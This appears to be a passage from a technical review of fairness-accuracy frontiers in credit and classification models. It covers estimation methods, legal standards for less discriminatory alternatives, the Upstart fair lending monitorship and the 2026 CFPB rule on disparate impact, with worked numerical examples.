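Test data give a reliable estimate of a model's loss and bias only if they weren't used to choose the model. Franks and Miroshnikov used them for several choices. They trained tree ensembles with 100 random settings and generally kept the one with the lowest test loss, excluding those whose training and test losses differed by 10% or more. They also used the test data to decide when to stop adding trees and to pick the frontier models from all the candidates.

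The last step favours models that score well by chance. The Bank Marketing test half has about 1,130 people in the protected group. If half of them are approved, chance gives the measured parity gap a standard error of about 0.015. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 0.05 and their errors are independent. The lowest measured gap will average about 0.02, so a frontier drawn through that model will look much better than any of them really is. In practice, neighbouring models in a sweep give similar scores to the same people, so their errors are far from independent and the lowest measured gap is closer to the true one. The lowest measured loss also tends to be too low, for the same reason.

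The optimism also grows with the number of candidates. The gradient methods stored up to 420 models each, predictor rescaling tried about 2,300, and optimal transport projection used 15 mixtures. This makes it more convincing that, on Bank Marketing, optimal transport projection did best with the fewest candidates and tree rebalancing did worst with 28 times as many. The order of methods with close results, as on COMPAS, is much less certain, especially since the paper describes only one random split of each dataset.

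The usual remedy is to divide the data into three parts, for training, choosing models and reporting results. With 2,261 protected people, each part would contain only about 750 of them, so the estimate of the frontier would be less biased but noisier. Repeating the procedure over many random splits would show how much the estimate varies.

### Comparing methods from the same starting point

Franks and Miroshnikov also trained neural networks from scratch with the same penalty. On Adult, the networks had a worse frontier than the adjusted tree ensembles, because even the best network was much less accurate than the original ensemble. On Bank Marketing, where overfitting reduced the trees' advantage, the networks beat several of the adjusted ensembles, including all the gradient-based corrections on the AUC and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. On COMPAS there was little difference.

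We cannot tell from the Adult result whether reducing bias during training is better than reducing it afterwards, because the two approaches started from models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify this mismatch as one of two common errors in comparisons of fairness methods. The other is comparing methods that leave different amounts of bias. In the example with two cut-offs, the frontier's error rate is 29.8% at a gap of 0.02 and 29.3% at a gap of 0.08. The error rates of two optimal methods could therefore differ by half a percentage point only because one met a tighter bias budget.

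Cruz and Hardt address both errors with "unprocessing", roughly the reverse of adjusting a trained model to make it fair. In the simplest case, we take the scores of a model trained for fairness and choose the cut-off for each group that gives the fewest errors, ignoring bias. If the model had used cut-offs of 0.56 for one group and 0.44 for the other on accurate scores, unprocessing would return both to 0.5. The resulting error rate shows how good the scores are. A researcher can then compare the methods without any fairness constraint, or after adjusting them all to the same level of bias.

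Cruz and Hardt ran thousands of model evaluations on several tabular datasets, measuring bias by differences in error rates between groups. They took the most accurate predictor and adjusted its decisions afterwards. None of the other methods they could run got beyond the resulting frontier. Hardt co-wrote the 2016 paper that proposed this adjustment, but the finding also agrees with the theory. The exact solutions apply group-specific cut-offs to each person's true probability, so applying such cut-offs to a good estimate of that probability should come close. However, the adjustment uses group membership when making decisions, so the result does not show what a US lender should do.

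Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) qualify this finding somewhat in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*. They train a neural network as usual, then retrain its final layer to balance accuracy against bias, giving that layer the person's group as an input. On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs, this did as well as or better than several ways of adjusting the same network's decisions. The retrained layer can reproduce separate cut-offs for each group while leaving the weights on its other inputs unchanged, so retraining searches a larger family of decision rules than adjusting cut-offs does. The two results can both hold because Chai and colleagues fixed the type of network, whereas Cruz and Hardt started from the most accurate predictor available.

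### The frontier of a model type and the frontier of the population

Chai and colleagues distinguish between a model-specific frontier, such as the best that any fairness method can achieve with a particular image network, and a model-agnostic frontier, the best that any classifier can achieve on the population. The model-agnostic frontier can never lie above the model-specific one. If a trained model is far above its model-specific frontier, better training could improve it. If it is close to that frontier but far above the model-agnostic one, the developer has to use a richer model family or accept the higher loss.

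Estimating a model family's frontier is difficult because nobody can search all the settings of a large network. Earlier estimates adjusted one trained network's decisions and treated the result as the limit. Chai and colleagues found that several actual methods did better than those limits. They instead search over four numbers. For loan decisions, these are the share of repayers approved and the share of defaulters rejected in each group. Accuracy is a weighted average of the four. The equalised odds gap is the difference between the groups' shares of repayers approved plus the difference between their shares of defaulters rejected. Maximising accuracy with a limit on this gap is a small convex problem that a computer solves immediately.

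The search also needs upper limits on the network's accuracy. Chai and colleagues assume that fairness methods cannot make a network more accurate than ordinary training does, either overall or within a group. For each group, they train networks on everyone's data and on that group's data alone, from several random starts, and use the higher accuracy as the limit.

With these limits, the equalised odds frontier was almost flat on all three datasets. Chai and colleagues take this as evidence that equalised odds need not reduce accuracy. The evidence is weak because the model's scores link each group's two rates, and the limits leave out that link. In the example with two cut-offs, each group's best accuracy is 71.25%. Setting all four rates to 0.7125 satisfies every limit and gives a gap of zero, so the estimated frontier is exactly flat. But no rule has these rates, because the only rule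 with 71.25% accuracy in group 0 approves 78% of its repayers and rejects 61% of its defaulters. The best rule that equalises both rates has cut-offs of about 0.567 and 0.433 and an accuracy of 70.7%.

The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on accuracy, which the network may not be able to reach. A method close to the limit must be good, but a large gap doesn't show that a better one is possible.

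For demographic parity, accuracy fell noticeably as the limit on the gap tightened. Chai and colleagues also prove that when repayment rates differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies both parity and equalised odds can be no more accurate than one that gives everybody the same decision. Under equalised odds, the parity gap equals the difference in repayment rates between groups times the difference between repayers' and defaulters' approval rates, so parity requires the lender to approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

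### Estimating the population frontier from soft labels

The population frontier depends only on each group's distribution of true probabilities. Sharma and colleagues therefore estimate it without training a fair classifier or using the predictors. Their data contain only each person's group and a soft label c, the probability of a positive outcome.

One part of the data gives the groups' sizes, which determine the parity cut-offs for a given multiplier μ through the exact solution. The other part gives the error rate and the parity gap at those cut-offs. Repeating this for different multipliers traces the frontier. At μ = 0 both cut-offs are 0.5, and the error rate is the Bayes error, the lowest any classifier can have.

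The theory assumes that the soft labels are the true probabilities and that they do not bunch up at particular values. If they did, a small error in a cut-off could change many decisions. Under these assumptions, the errors in the estimates shrink towards zero as one over the square root of the sample size. The guarantees are very cautious. To ensure with 95% probability that the estimated error rate is within one percentage point of the true rate, the bound requires about 860,000 people in the second part alone. In practice, an average over 10,000 people would usually be that close.

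The smaller a group's share of the population, the further its parity cut-off moves, and the more an error in estimating that share matters. With μ = 0.06, the bound requires about 1,300 people in the first part to place the cut-off within 0.01 for a group that makes up half the population, and about 790,000 for a group that makes up a tenth.

These guarantees apply to one multiplier chosen in advance. They extend to a fixed grid of multipliers, because the chance that at least one point is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. Sharma and colleagues use a bisection search, which picks each multiplier from earlier estimates of bias on the same data, so this argument does not cover it. They expect a stronger guarantee for all multipliers at once is possible but have not proved it.

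Sharma and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known probabilities, on CIFAR-10H, an image dataset whose soft labels average several people's judgements, and on Adult, where a logistic regression supplied the soft labels. Averaged over five runs, their curve lay below those of three fairness algorithms, including the reductions approach, and varied least between runs. A fourth method, MIFPO, gave an even lower curve for demographic parity in almost all cases. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO minimises a different quantity, which lies below any frontier measured on the same data.

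Several of the algorithms had error rates well above the Bayes error even without a fairness requirement. Sharma and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause. The result also supports Cruz and Hardt's warning, because these algorithms start from a weak baseline before any attempt to reduce bias.

On Adult, however, the estimated curve may lie below the others only because the estimate is wrong. If people have a true probability of 0.7 but the soft labels are 0.9, the estimated error rate is 10% when the lowest possible rate is 30%. The estimate can also be too high if the soft labels are too coarse. If half the applicants have a probability of 0.9 and half 0.3, but the logistic regression gives them all 0.6, the estimate is 40%, although a better model could get down to 20%. A lender using this method should check that the soft labels are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the people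 with a label of 0.7 repay, but this check would not detect labels that are too coarse.

The estimated frontier also assumes that the classifier may use group membership. Sharma and colleagues say that predicting group membership could extend the method to group-blind classifiers, but would take more data.

### When only approved applicants have outcomes

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan. It therefore cannot compute the error rate for all applicants, but it can compute the parity gap, which depends only on decisions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study what we can infer about the frontier from such data. Each point on their frontier has three coordinates: the error rate for each of the two groups and the size of the bias. They do not allow the models to use group membership.

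Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. Loan officers approved 700 of them, of whom 600 repaid and 100 defaulted, and nobody knows how many of the other 300 would have repaid. A model under review rejects this kind of applicant. If u of the 300 would have repaid, rejecting everyone makes 600 + u mistakes and approving everyone makes 100 + (300 − u). Rejecting everyone makes 200 + 2u more mistakes, so it is worse by at least 200 whatever the missing outcomes are. If the officers had approved only 600 people, of whom 480 repaid, the difference would be 2u − 40 with u between 0 and 400, so either policy could make fewer mistakes.

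In both cases the model looks best when u = 0, meaning every unseen outcome agrees with its decision. Liu and colleagues prove that this is the only case a reviewer has to check, even with many kinds of applicant and a limit on bias. If the model is off the frontier under this assumption, it is off the frontier under any assumption, and a single alternative model lowers both groups' error rates without increasing the parity gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. The calculation also gives the largest improvement a lender can guarantee for both groups.

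The result applies to yes-or-no outcomes, with loss measured by the error rate and bias by the parity gap. It also requires the officers to have approved some applicants of every kind, including some who repaid and some who defaulted. A lender that has always applied a strict cut-off fails this requirement because it has no outcomes for applicants below it.

When some outcomes are missing, the frontier is uncertain without further assumptions. Liu and colleagues describe the region of all points that could be on the frontier for some pattern of missing outcomes. Different points may require different patterns, so a curve drawn through the region may not be the frontier of any one population.

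This uncertainty disappears under a stronger assumption, that approval depends only on the recorded predictors and chance. Approved applicants can then represent rejected ones with the same file. If the officers approve 20% of applicants with a given file, each approved applicant counts five times. The assumption fails if the officers also relied on an interview or document that is missing from the file and helps predict repayment. Approving a few applicants at random would make the assumption true for those applicants, though some of them would default.

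The approval probabilities have to be estimated, often with machine learning. Liu and colleagues estimate each person's probabilities from a part of the data that excludes that person. They also add a correction that makes small errors in these probabilities nearly cancel. If the machine-learning estimates improve fast enough with more data, the error in the estimated frontier shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size and has a known distribution in large samples. Researchers can then construct confidence sets, which are regions that contain the frontier with a chosen probability.

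To test whether a model is on the frontier, Liu and colleagues compare its estimated position with the estimated frontier. If the model is on the frontier, the main errors in the two estimates cancel, leaving no useful distribution from which to set a rejection threshold. They therefore adopt a step from an earlier paper by Liu and Molinari, in which a coin toss for each person decides which estimate counts that person 1.5 times and which counts them 0.5 times. The errors then no longer cancel, so the threshold can be set to give a chosen rate of false alarms. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied their methods to real data.

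### Extrapolating from small models

For a very large model, even a few training runs may be too expensive. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the frontiers of small models and extrapolating to the large one. It uses cross-entropy as the loss and the difference between the groups' average scores as the bias d.

They derive an upper bound on the lowest loss at each level of bias. With their constants renamed, it is

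B(N, n) + s[−r log(m − d) − (1 − r) log(1 − m + d)] + a correction

N is the number of parameters in the model and n is the number of training records. The expression in square brackets is the cross-entropy of giving everyone in the disadvantaged group the score m − d when a share r of them have a positive outcome. The correction allows for the spread of scores within that group. The constants s, r and m describe the population, so they do not depend on the model's size. Only B depends on N and n, so making the model larger moves the whole frontier down without changing its shape. Earlier work on scaling suggests that B falls towards a constant as N and n grow, with one term proportional to a negative power of N and another to a negative power of n.

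The derivation assumes that the predictors are independent of the group and that belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers the log-odds of a positive outcome by a fixed amount. Cen and colleagues treat each model on the frontier as if it came from ordinary training on a population with a different reduction. If the reduction is zero, the groups have equal outcomes and the trained model has no gap. They also assume that training works equally well on all these populations and shifts both groups' average scores by the same amount. They consider this reasonable for large models on difficult tasks.

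To use the formula, an auditor trains small models with different penalty weights, takes the lower convex hull of the results, and fits seven constants, for which seven small models are in principle enough. Cen and colleagues tested the approach on 10,000 simulated records with 20 predictors, using 100 penalty weights and three runs for each. The formula fitted the frontiers of networks of several sizes well, even though group membership depended on the predictors, which violates one of the assumptions. They did not vary the number of records, so they did not test that part of the formula.

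Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because trained models never lie below the true frontier and the formula is an upper bound. This reasoning does not apply to the extrapolated curve, because the formula is no longer a bound once an auditor has fitted its constants to data. They also suggest choosing a fit that lies entirely below the observed points. Such a curve can lie below the true frontier too, which would make a good model look as if it could be improved.

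They also found that many sets of constants fitted the same points. Suppose that at some level of bias the loss, measured from a fixed baseline, is 0.10 for a network with 100 parameters and 0.05 for one with 1,000. A curve that falls towards 0 and a curve that falls towards 0.04 can both pass through these points. For a network with a million parameters, the first curve gives a loss of 0.006 and the second gives 0.040. Measuring more sizes would narrow the range, but the best check is to fit the curve without the largest model that is practical to train, then see how well it predicts that model's loss.

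## Choosing a point on the frontier

Every point on the frontier is efficient, so a lender has to choose among them by deciding how many extra errors it will accept for a given reduction in bias.

### Reading the multiplier as a price

In the example with two cut-offs, the shadow price is 0.06 at a gap of 0.10, so narrowing the gap by another percentage point adds about 60 errors per 100,000 applicants. To do this, the lender changes about 500 decisions. It rejects 250 more people in group 0, of whom about 140 would have repaid, and approves 250 more in group 1, of whom about 140 will default. The net effect is 30 fewer repaid loans and 30 more defaults. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $1,000, narrowing the gap costs the lender $60,000, or $120 per changed decision.

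The price rises as the gap narrows:

| Change in the gap | Extra errors per 100,000 applicants |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.24 | 2 |
| 0.20 to 0.19 | 22 |
| 0.10 to 0.09 | 62 |
| 0.05 to 0.04 | 82 |
| 0.01 to 0 | 98 |

A lender willing to accept 60 extra errors for each point cut from the gap should stop near 0.10, and one willing to accept 100 should continue to parity. Choosing a penalty weight ω means choosing how many extra errors to accept per point. A lender already on the frontier with a gap of 0.20 has in effect declined to accept 22 more errors per 100,000 applicants to cut the next point, and its managers or a regulator can ask whether that is defensible.

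### Fixing a budget or fixing a price

Companies and regulators often have to write a rule before anyone has traced the frontier. They can fix a bias budget and let the rate at which loss trades off against bias vary, or fix that rate and let the bias vary. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the analogous economic choice, between fixing a quantity and fixing a price, for a regulator who is unsure of firms' costs.

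Suppose the added error rate is still 0.2 times the square of the reduction in the gap, but the most accurate rule is equally likely to have a gap of 0.20 or 0.30. The regulator considers a budget of 0.10 and a price of 0.06:

| Rule | Gap of the most accurate rule | Final gap | Added error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Budget of 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
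| Price of 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Price of 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

A bias budget leaves the number of added errors uncertain, while a fixed penalty on bias leaves uncertain how much bias will remain. The average final gap is 0.10 under both rules, but the penalty adds fewer errors on average, 0.45 points against 0.50, because it reduces the gap more where each reduction adds fewer errors.

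Whether this saving is worth having depends on how quickly the marginal harm from bias rises with the gap. Suppose that, in the same units as the error rate, one more unit of bias at a gap of b does harm of 0.06 + k(b − 0.10). When k is zero, every unit is equally harmful, and the penalty is better than the budget. When k is positive, moving from a gap of 0.10 to 0.15 adds more harm than moving from 0.10 to 0.05 avoids. The average extra harm is k × 0.05²/2 = 0.00125k, while the penalty saves 0.0005 in errors, so the penalty is better only if k is below 0.4, which is also the rate at which the multiplier rises as the gap narrows. This matches Weitzman's general result that a price, which corresponds to the penalty here, is better when the marginal benefit changes more slowly than the marginal cost.

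A legal threshold favours a budget because harm rises abruptly once the threshold is crossed. The view that equal treatment is a right also favours a budget. If the two cases in the table are two lenders, the penalised form lets one lender's applicants face a gap three times as large as the other's, and having fewer errors across the industry does little for those applicants.

The penalty on the excess over a budget, ρ max(0, B − b), combines the two approaches. It holds the lender to the budget only as long as reducing bias adds no more than ρ to the loss per unit of bias removed. With b = 0.10 and ρ = 0.07, a lender starting from a bias of 0.20 meets the budget. A lender starting from 0.30 stops at 0.125, because going further would add more than 0.07 per unit. A lender that can trace its own curve needs these rules less, since it can compare the gap and the added errors directly when choosing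 a point.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

US discrimination law has traditionally set neither a bias budget nor a penalty weight. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful without intent to discriminate, and courts generally apply a three-step test. The plaintiff first shows that the practice disproportionately affects a protected group. The defendant then shows that it serves a legitimate business need. Finally, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served that need. Cen and colleagues, writing about employment law, map these steps onto the plane of bias and loss. The first step establishes the model's bias, the second establishes the performance the defendant needs, and the third tests whether any attainable model has less bias and no more loss.

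On this reading, only a model above the frontier has an alternative. A lender whose model has a gap of 0.25 and an error rate of 29.2% could reduce the gap to 0.10 without making more errors. A lender whose model has the same gap and an error rate of 28.75% is on the frontier and could not reduce the gap without making more errors.

The answer changes if the law allows a small loss of accuracy. Allowing the second lender 0.05 percentage points more error lowers the smallest attainable gap from 0.25 to 0.20, and allowing 0.20 points more lowers it to 0.15. A test that requires exactly equal accuracy rules out the reductions in the gap that add the least error.

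Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reviews the legal standards then in force, which did not settle whether a less discriminatory alternative must perform exactly as well as the original model. Under the commentary on the federal credit regulation, the test was whether less disparate means could "reasonably" achieve the business need as well, while examiners' procedures referred to an "approximately equally effective" alternative. Some courts required alternatives to be "equally effective", though others said that phrase need not mean identical. No agency or court had set a numerical threshold.

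The result also depends on which models count as alternatives. Wilms and Heitz point out that a frontier traced within one class of models cannot show that no alternative exists, because a better model may lie outside that class. A frontier can also be too broad. If its rules use group membership, a US lender's model may be far above it and still have no lawful alternative. The defendant must also have been able to find the alternative without undue hardship, which a theoretical frontier does not establish.

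Someone suing will find it hard to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. They usually have less data, computing power and expertise than the defendant, and Cen and colleagues note that developers often protect their models and training data as trade secrets. For these reasons, Cen and colleagues extrapolate the frontier from small models.

### The Upstart case

Upstart is a US lending platform that uses a machine-learning model to estimate the risks that a borrower will default or repay early. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage borrowers of colour. The three organisations agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm's public reports describe in unusual detail a search for alternatives to a real credit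 model.

The monitor measured disparities by the adverse impact ratio, the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. It investigated further when the ratio was below 0.90. In the example with two cut-offs, where half of all applicants get loans, a ratio of 0.90 corresponds to a parity gap of about 0.05. Upstart's ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The monitor did not find that individual inputs were likely acting as close proxies for race.

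It then searched for alternatives by retraining the model with different sets of variables and different training settings. This changes the model family without putting a bias penalty in the training objective, so better compromises may well have existed. Most candidates were too inaccurate or did not improve the ratios. The 2022 report concentrates on two:

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
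|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 4 would have brought every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90. The public report omits the ratios, so outsiders cannot calculate the profit lost per unit of bias removed. The number of accepted offers is a rough substitute for the bias measure. Between the existing model and Model 2, each 1% increase in accepted offers reduced expected profit by about 1%. Between Model 2 and Model 4, each 1% increase reduced it by about 1.3%, and this growing loss is what a convex frontier would produce.

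These profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are true, so any departure from those predictions looks like a mistake. But the monitor found signs that the model predicted too many defaults, so some of the additional borrowers may have been safer than the calculation implies. Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the existing model did. Upstart itself would have earned more in fees from the additional loans while its partners earned less profit, although unhappy partners could later have taken their money elsewhere.

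The monitor and Upstart disagreed over how much extra error was acceptable. Upstart evaluates a model by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest, and the results vary with the split. The monitor estimated that the existing model's average error had a standard error of 10 points. It proposed accepting any alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points higher, if the alternative also met other conditions, such as not creating new disparities for another group. Model 2 qualified, but Model 4 did not. Upstart instead tested both models on the same splits and looked at the differences between their results.

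Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out which model is more accurate. Suppose a model has errors of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 on five splits, and an alternative has 5 points more error on each. The standard error of the first model's average is about 7, so the monitor's rule accepts the alternative, even though it did worse every time. The monitor argued that Upstart, by deploying a model with uncertain performance, had accepted any performance within that range. This does not follow, because an investor who does not know next year's return can still prefer a lower fee. The width of the range also depends on the testing procedure. With 15 splits instead of 5, the monitor calculated a range closer to 5 points, though it thought this was probably too narrow.

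The monitor's argument about the size of the difference is stronger. A paired test can detect a difference too small to matter, and with enough data it will reject almost any alternative that is less accurate at all. In one experiment, an alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the following quarter. This is suggestive at best, because the monitor had used later data, including that quarter, to decide which variables to drop.

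Upstart's own practice also implies some tolerance for small differences in error. Because updates have costs, it typically replaced its model only if the new one improved the error by at least 1 point. Other lenders set explicit limits, such as a 5% fall in a standard accuracy measure. A lender could combine the two sides' methods by deciding how much lost accuracy would matter to the business, then using paired tests to check that an alternative stays within that limit. The lender would then be minimising bias under an openly stated limit on loss.

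No such agreement followed. Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor recommended using its method on future versions, rather than adopting Model 2. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations but rejected this one. Upstart argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because the banks and investors that fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor conceded that a court might agree, but warned that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it must match the existing model exactly, and that elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart says on its website that it offered an alternative model of its own, but the monitor did not validate Upstart's claims about that model.

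### The legal position in late 2026

Federal credit regulation no longer supports the search that the monitor carried out. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, provides that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The previous regulation based the opposite position on congressional reports from the 1970s. The CFPB points out that the Act's text lacks the kind of language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes.

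The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so the change does not let lenders use race or sex as an input. It also restricts another way of reducing disparities, special purpose credit programmes, which are designed for people who would otherwise have difficulty getting credit. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for these programmes, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page.

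Mortgages are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims. The Court has not decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them, as the CFPB notes in its rule. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulations. Removing them would not overturn the Court's decision, but it would leave judges with less official guidance on what counts as an adequate alternative.

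Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington in May, include BLDS, a firm that worked on the Upstart monitorship. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). For now, lenders making personal loans face much less federal legal pressure to look for alternatives than mortgage lenders do.

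### When a smaller gap harms both groups

Choosing a point by its bias and loss assumes that reducing bias benefits someone. Hu and Chen (2020) dispute this in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*. They tighten a fairness limit on a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and track how its decisions change. Over some ranges of the limit, tightening it leaves both groups worse off.

The example with two cut-offs can produce the same result. Suppose a borrower gains 1 unit of benefit from a loan if they repay it and loses 1 unit if they default. To reduce the gap from 0.25 to 0.10, the lender rejects people in group 0 with a 50% to 56% chance of repaying, who would have benefited on average. It approves people in group 1 with a 44% to 50% chance, who are harmed on average. Each group loses 4.5 units of benefit per 1,000 members.

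Whether each group gains or loses from the change depends on how harmful a default is. If a default does half as much harm as a repaid loan does good, group 1 gains and only group 0 loses. Both groups lose when the harm is between about 0.89 and 1.13 times the benefit. The lender's records don't contain this ratio, and it probably varies a lot with the type of loan and the borrower's circumstances.

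One reply is to calculate each group's benefit at every frontier point and reject any point that is worse for both groups than a less restrictive one. Another is to replace the gap with a measure of benefit. Wilms and Heitz's framework allows the benefit of the worst-off group, a total that gives disadvantaged groups more weight, or a minimum level for every group. If a default does as much harm as a repaid loan does good, maximising the worst-off group's benefit leaves both cut-offs at 0.5. The parity gap then stays at 0.25, because changing who gets a loan cannot raise group 1's benefit further.

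### What a gap cannot distinguish

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that common fairness measures are poor guides to whether decisions are fair or beneficial. One reason is that a group's approval rate depends on its whole distribution of risk, not only on the standard the lender applies. With both cut-offs at 0.5, the lender applies the same standard to everyone but has a gap of 0.25. At exact parity, the gap is zero but the standards differ, because the lender requires a 60% chance of repaying from group 0 and only 40% from group 1.

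This is a strong objection to treating a gap as proof of discrimination, but the monitor treated a low approval ratio as a reason to look for alternatives and said that disparities alone did not show a violation. It deliberately did not adjust the ratio for creditworthiness, because a legitimate criterion may still have a less discriminatory substitute. When two models score the same applicants, differences in the groups' underlying risk cannot explain why one model has a smaller gap.

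A model can still narrow the gap in undesirable ways, such as by predicting less accurately for one group. The monitor therefore ruled out alternatives that reduced disparities for one protected group but predicted risk much less accurately for another. Applying the same cut-off to every group can also be unfair if the estimated probabilities are wrong. For example, if the records understate how often group 1 repays, a cut-off of 0.5 on those estimates holds that group to a stricter standard.

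### Which group bears the errors

The overall error rate does not show how errors are divided between groups. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel object that training with a fairness penalty can produce inefficient models, meaning that another model would be at least as accurate for every group and more accurate for one. In the example, this happens at a gap of 0.10, where both groups have an error rate of 29.2%, compared with 28.75% under the unconstrained rule. Their BADR framework avoids this by considering only models that minimise a weighted average of the groups' losses, and choosing the weights to improve fairness.

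In this example, though, every such average is lowest with both cut-offs at 0.5, so BADR would leave the parity gap at 0.25. The inefficiency is a serious defect if the aim is accurate decisions for each group. If the aim is more equal access to credit, a lender can reasonably accept the additional errors that this requires.

Liang, Lu and Mu, later joined by Okumura, build a frontier from the two groups' error rates. One model dominates another if neither group's error rate is higher and the difference between the rates is no larger, with at least one of the three strictly smaller. Sometimes every model on this frontier is efficient in the two error rates, meaning that neither rate can be lowered without raising the other. But if the lowest possible rates are 10% for group 0 and 20% for group 1, and one model achieves both, the lender can narrow the difference only by making more mistakes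 about group 0, without reducing mistakes about group 1. Models that narrow it this way are still on the frontier, because someone might value equality enough to choose them.

When bias means the difference in error rates, the example with two cut-offs has no conflict between loss and bias. The unconstrained rule gives each group its lowest possible error rate, and the two rates are equal, so the frontier is a single point. Liu and colleagues add the parity gap to the two error rates as a third coordinate. The frontier becomes a surface, since many combinations of cut-offs are undominated at the same parity gap. To reach a gap of 0.10, the lender could give both groups an error rate of 29.2%, or leave group 1's at 28.75% and raise group 0's to 30.55%.

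Minimising the overall error rate selects one of these combinations. It moves a smaller group's cut-off further, which can raise that group's error rate sharply. Suppose group 1 makes up a tenth of applicants and the lender requires exact parity. The rule with the fewest errors has cut-offs of 0.52 for group 0 and 0.32 for group 1. The overall error rate rises by 0.45 percentage points, compared with 1.25 points when the groups are the same size. But the error rate rises by 0.05 points in group 0 and by 4.05 points in group 1. A lender who looks only at bias and overall loss would see the small overall rise and miss that about 90% of the added errors fall on the smaller group.
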